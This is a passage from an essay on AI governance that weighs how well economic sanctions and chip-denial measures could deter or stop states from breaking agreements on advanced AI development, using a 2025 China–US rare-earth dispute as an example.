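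All of this works less well against a great power. It can veto the decision, retaliate and survive a long embargo, and other states may depend on it too much to join in. A defender of sanctions could reply that great powers are also vulnerable to each other. In April 2025, China restricted exports of several rare earth metals two days after the United States announced new tariffs. Within about two months, shortages of rare earth magnets had stopped some car production in the United States, Europe and Japan, and in June China and the United States agreed on terms for easing their restrictions.

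That episode shows that economic pressure between great powers can hurt within weeks. But it ended in a bargain between two countries that could each damage the other, and the dispute was about trade measures that either could reverse. A government that expected an AI project to decide its future would have far more reason to hold out. Economic ties could still help the United States and China restrain each other, but neither would be submitting to a council. Finke similarly thinks reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, but he considers it uncertain whether they will.

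The strongest objection is that sanctions would be too slow. Successful economic sanctions have taken years on average, while the run in the example takes 29 days. Denial measures can work faster, but only against a state that still has to import its chips or build its data centre, or one that rents its computing abroad. If a state already owns its chips and data centre, only a lock on the chips or control over the site would be fast enough, and the state would have to have accepted these measures before the violation.

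Defenders can also argue that sanctions don't have to stop a violation in progress if the prospect of losing trade and chips for years deters governments from attempting one. This argument is persuasive for violations that bring a modest advantage, but much weaker if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will no longer have to fear sanctions.
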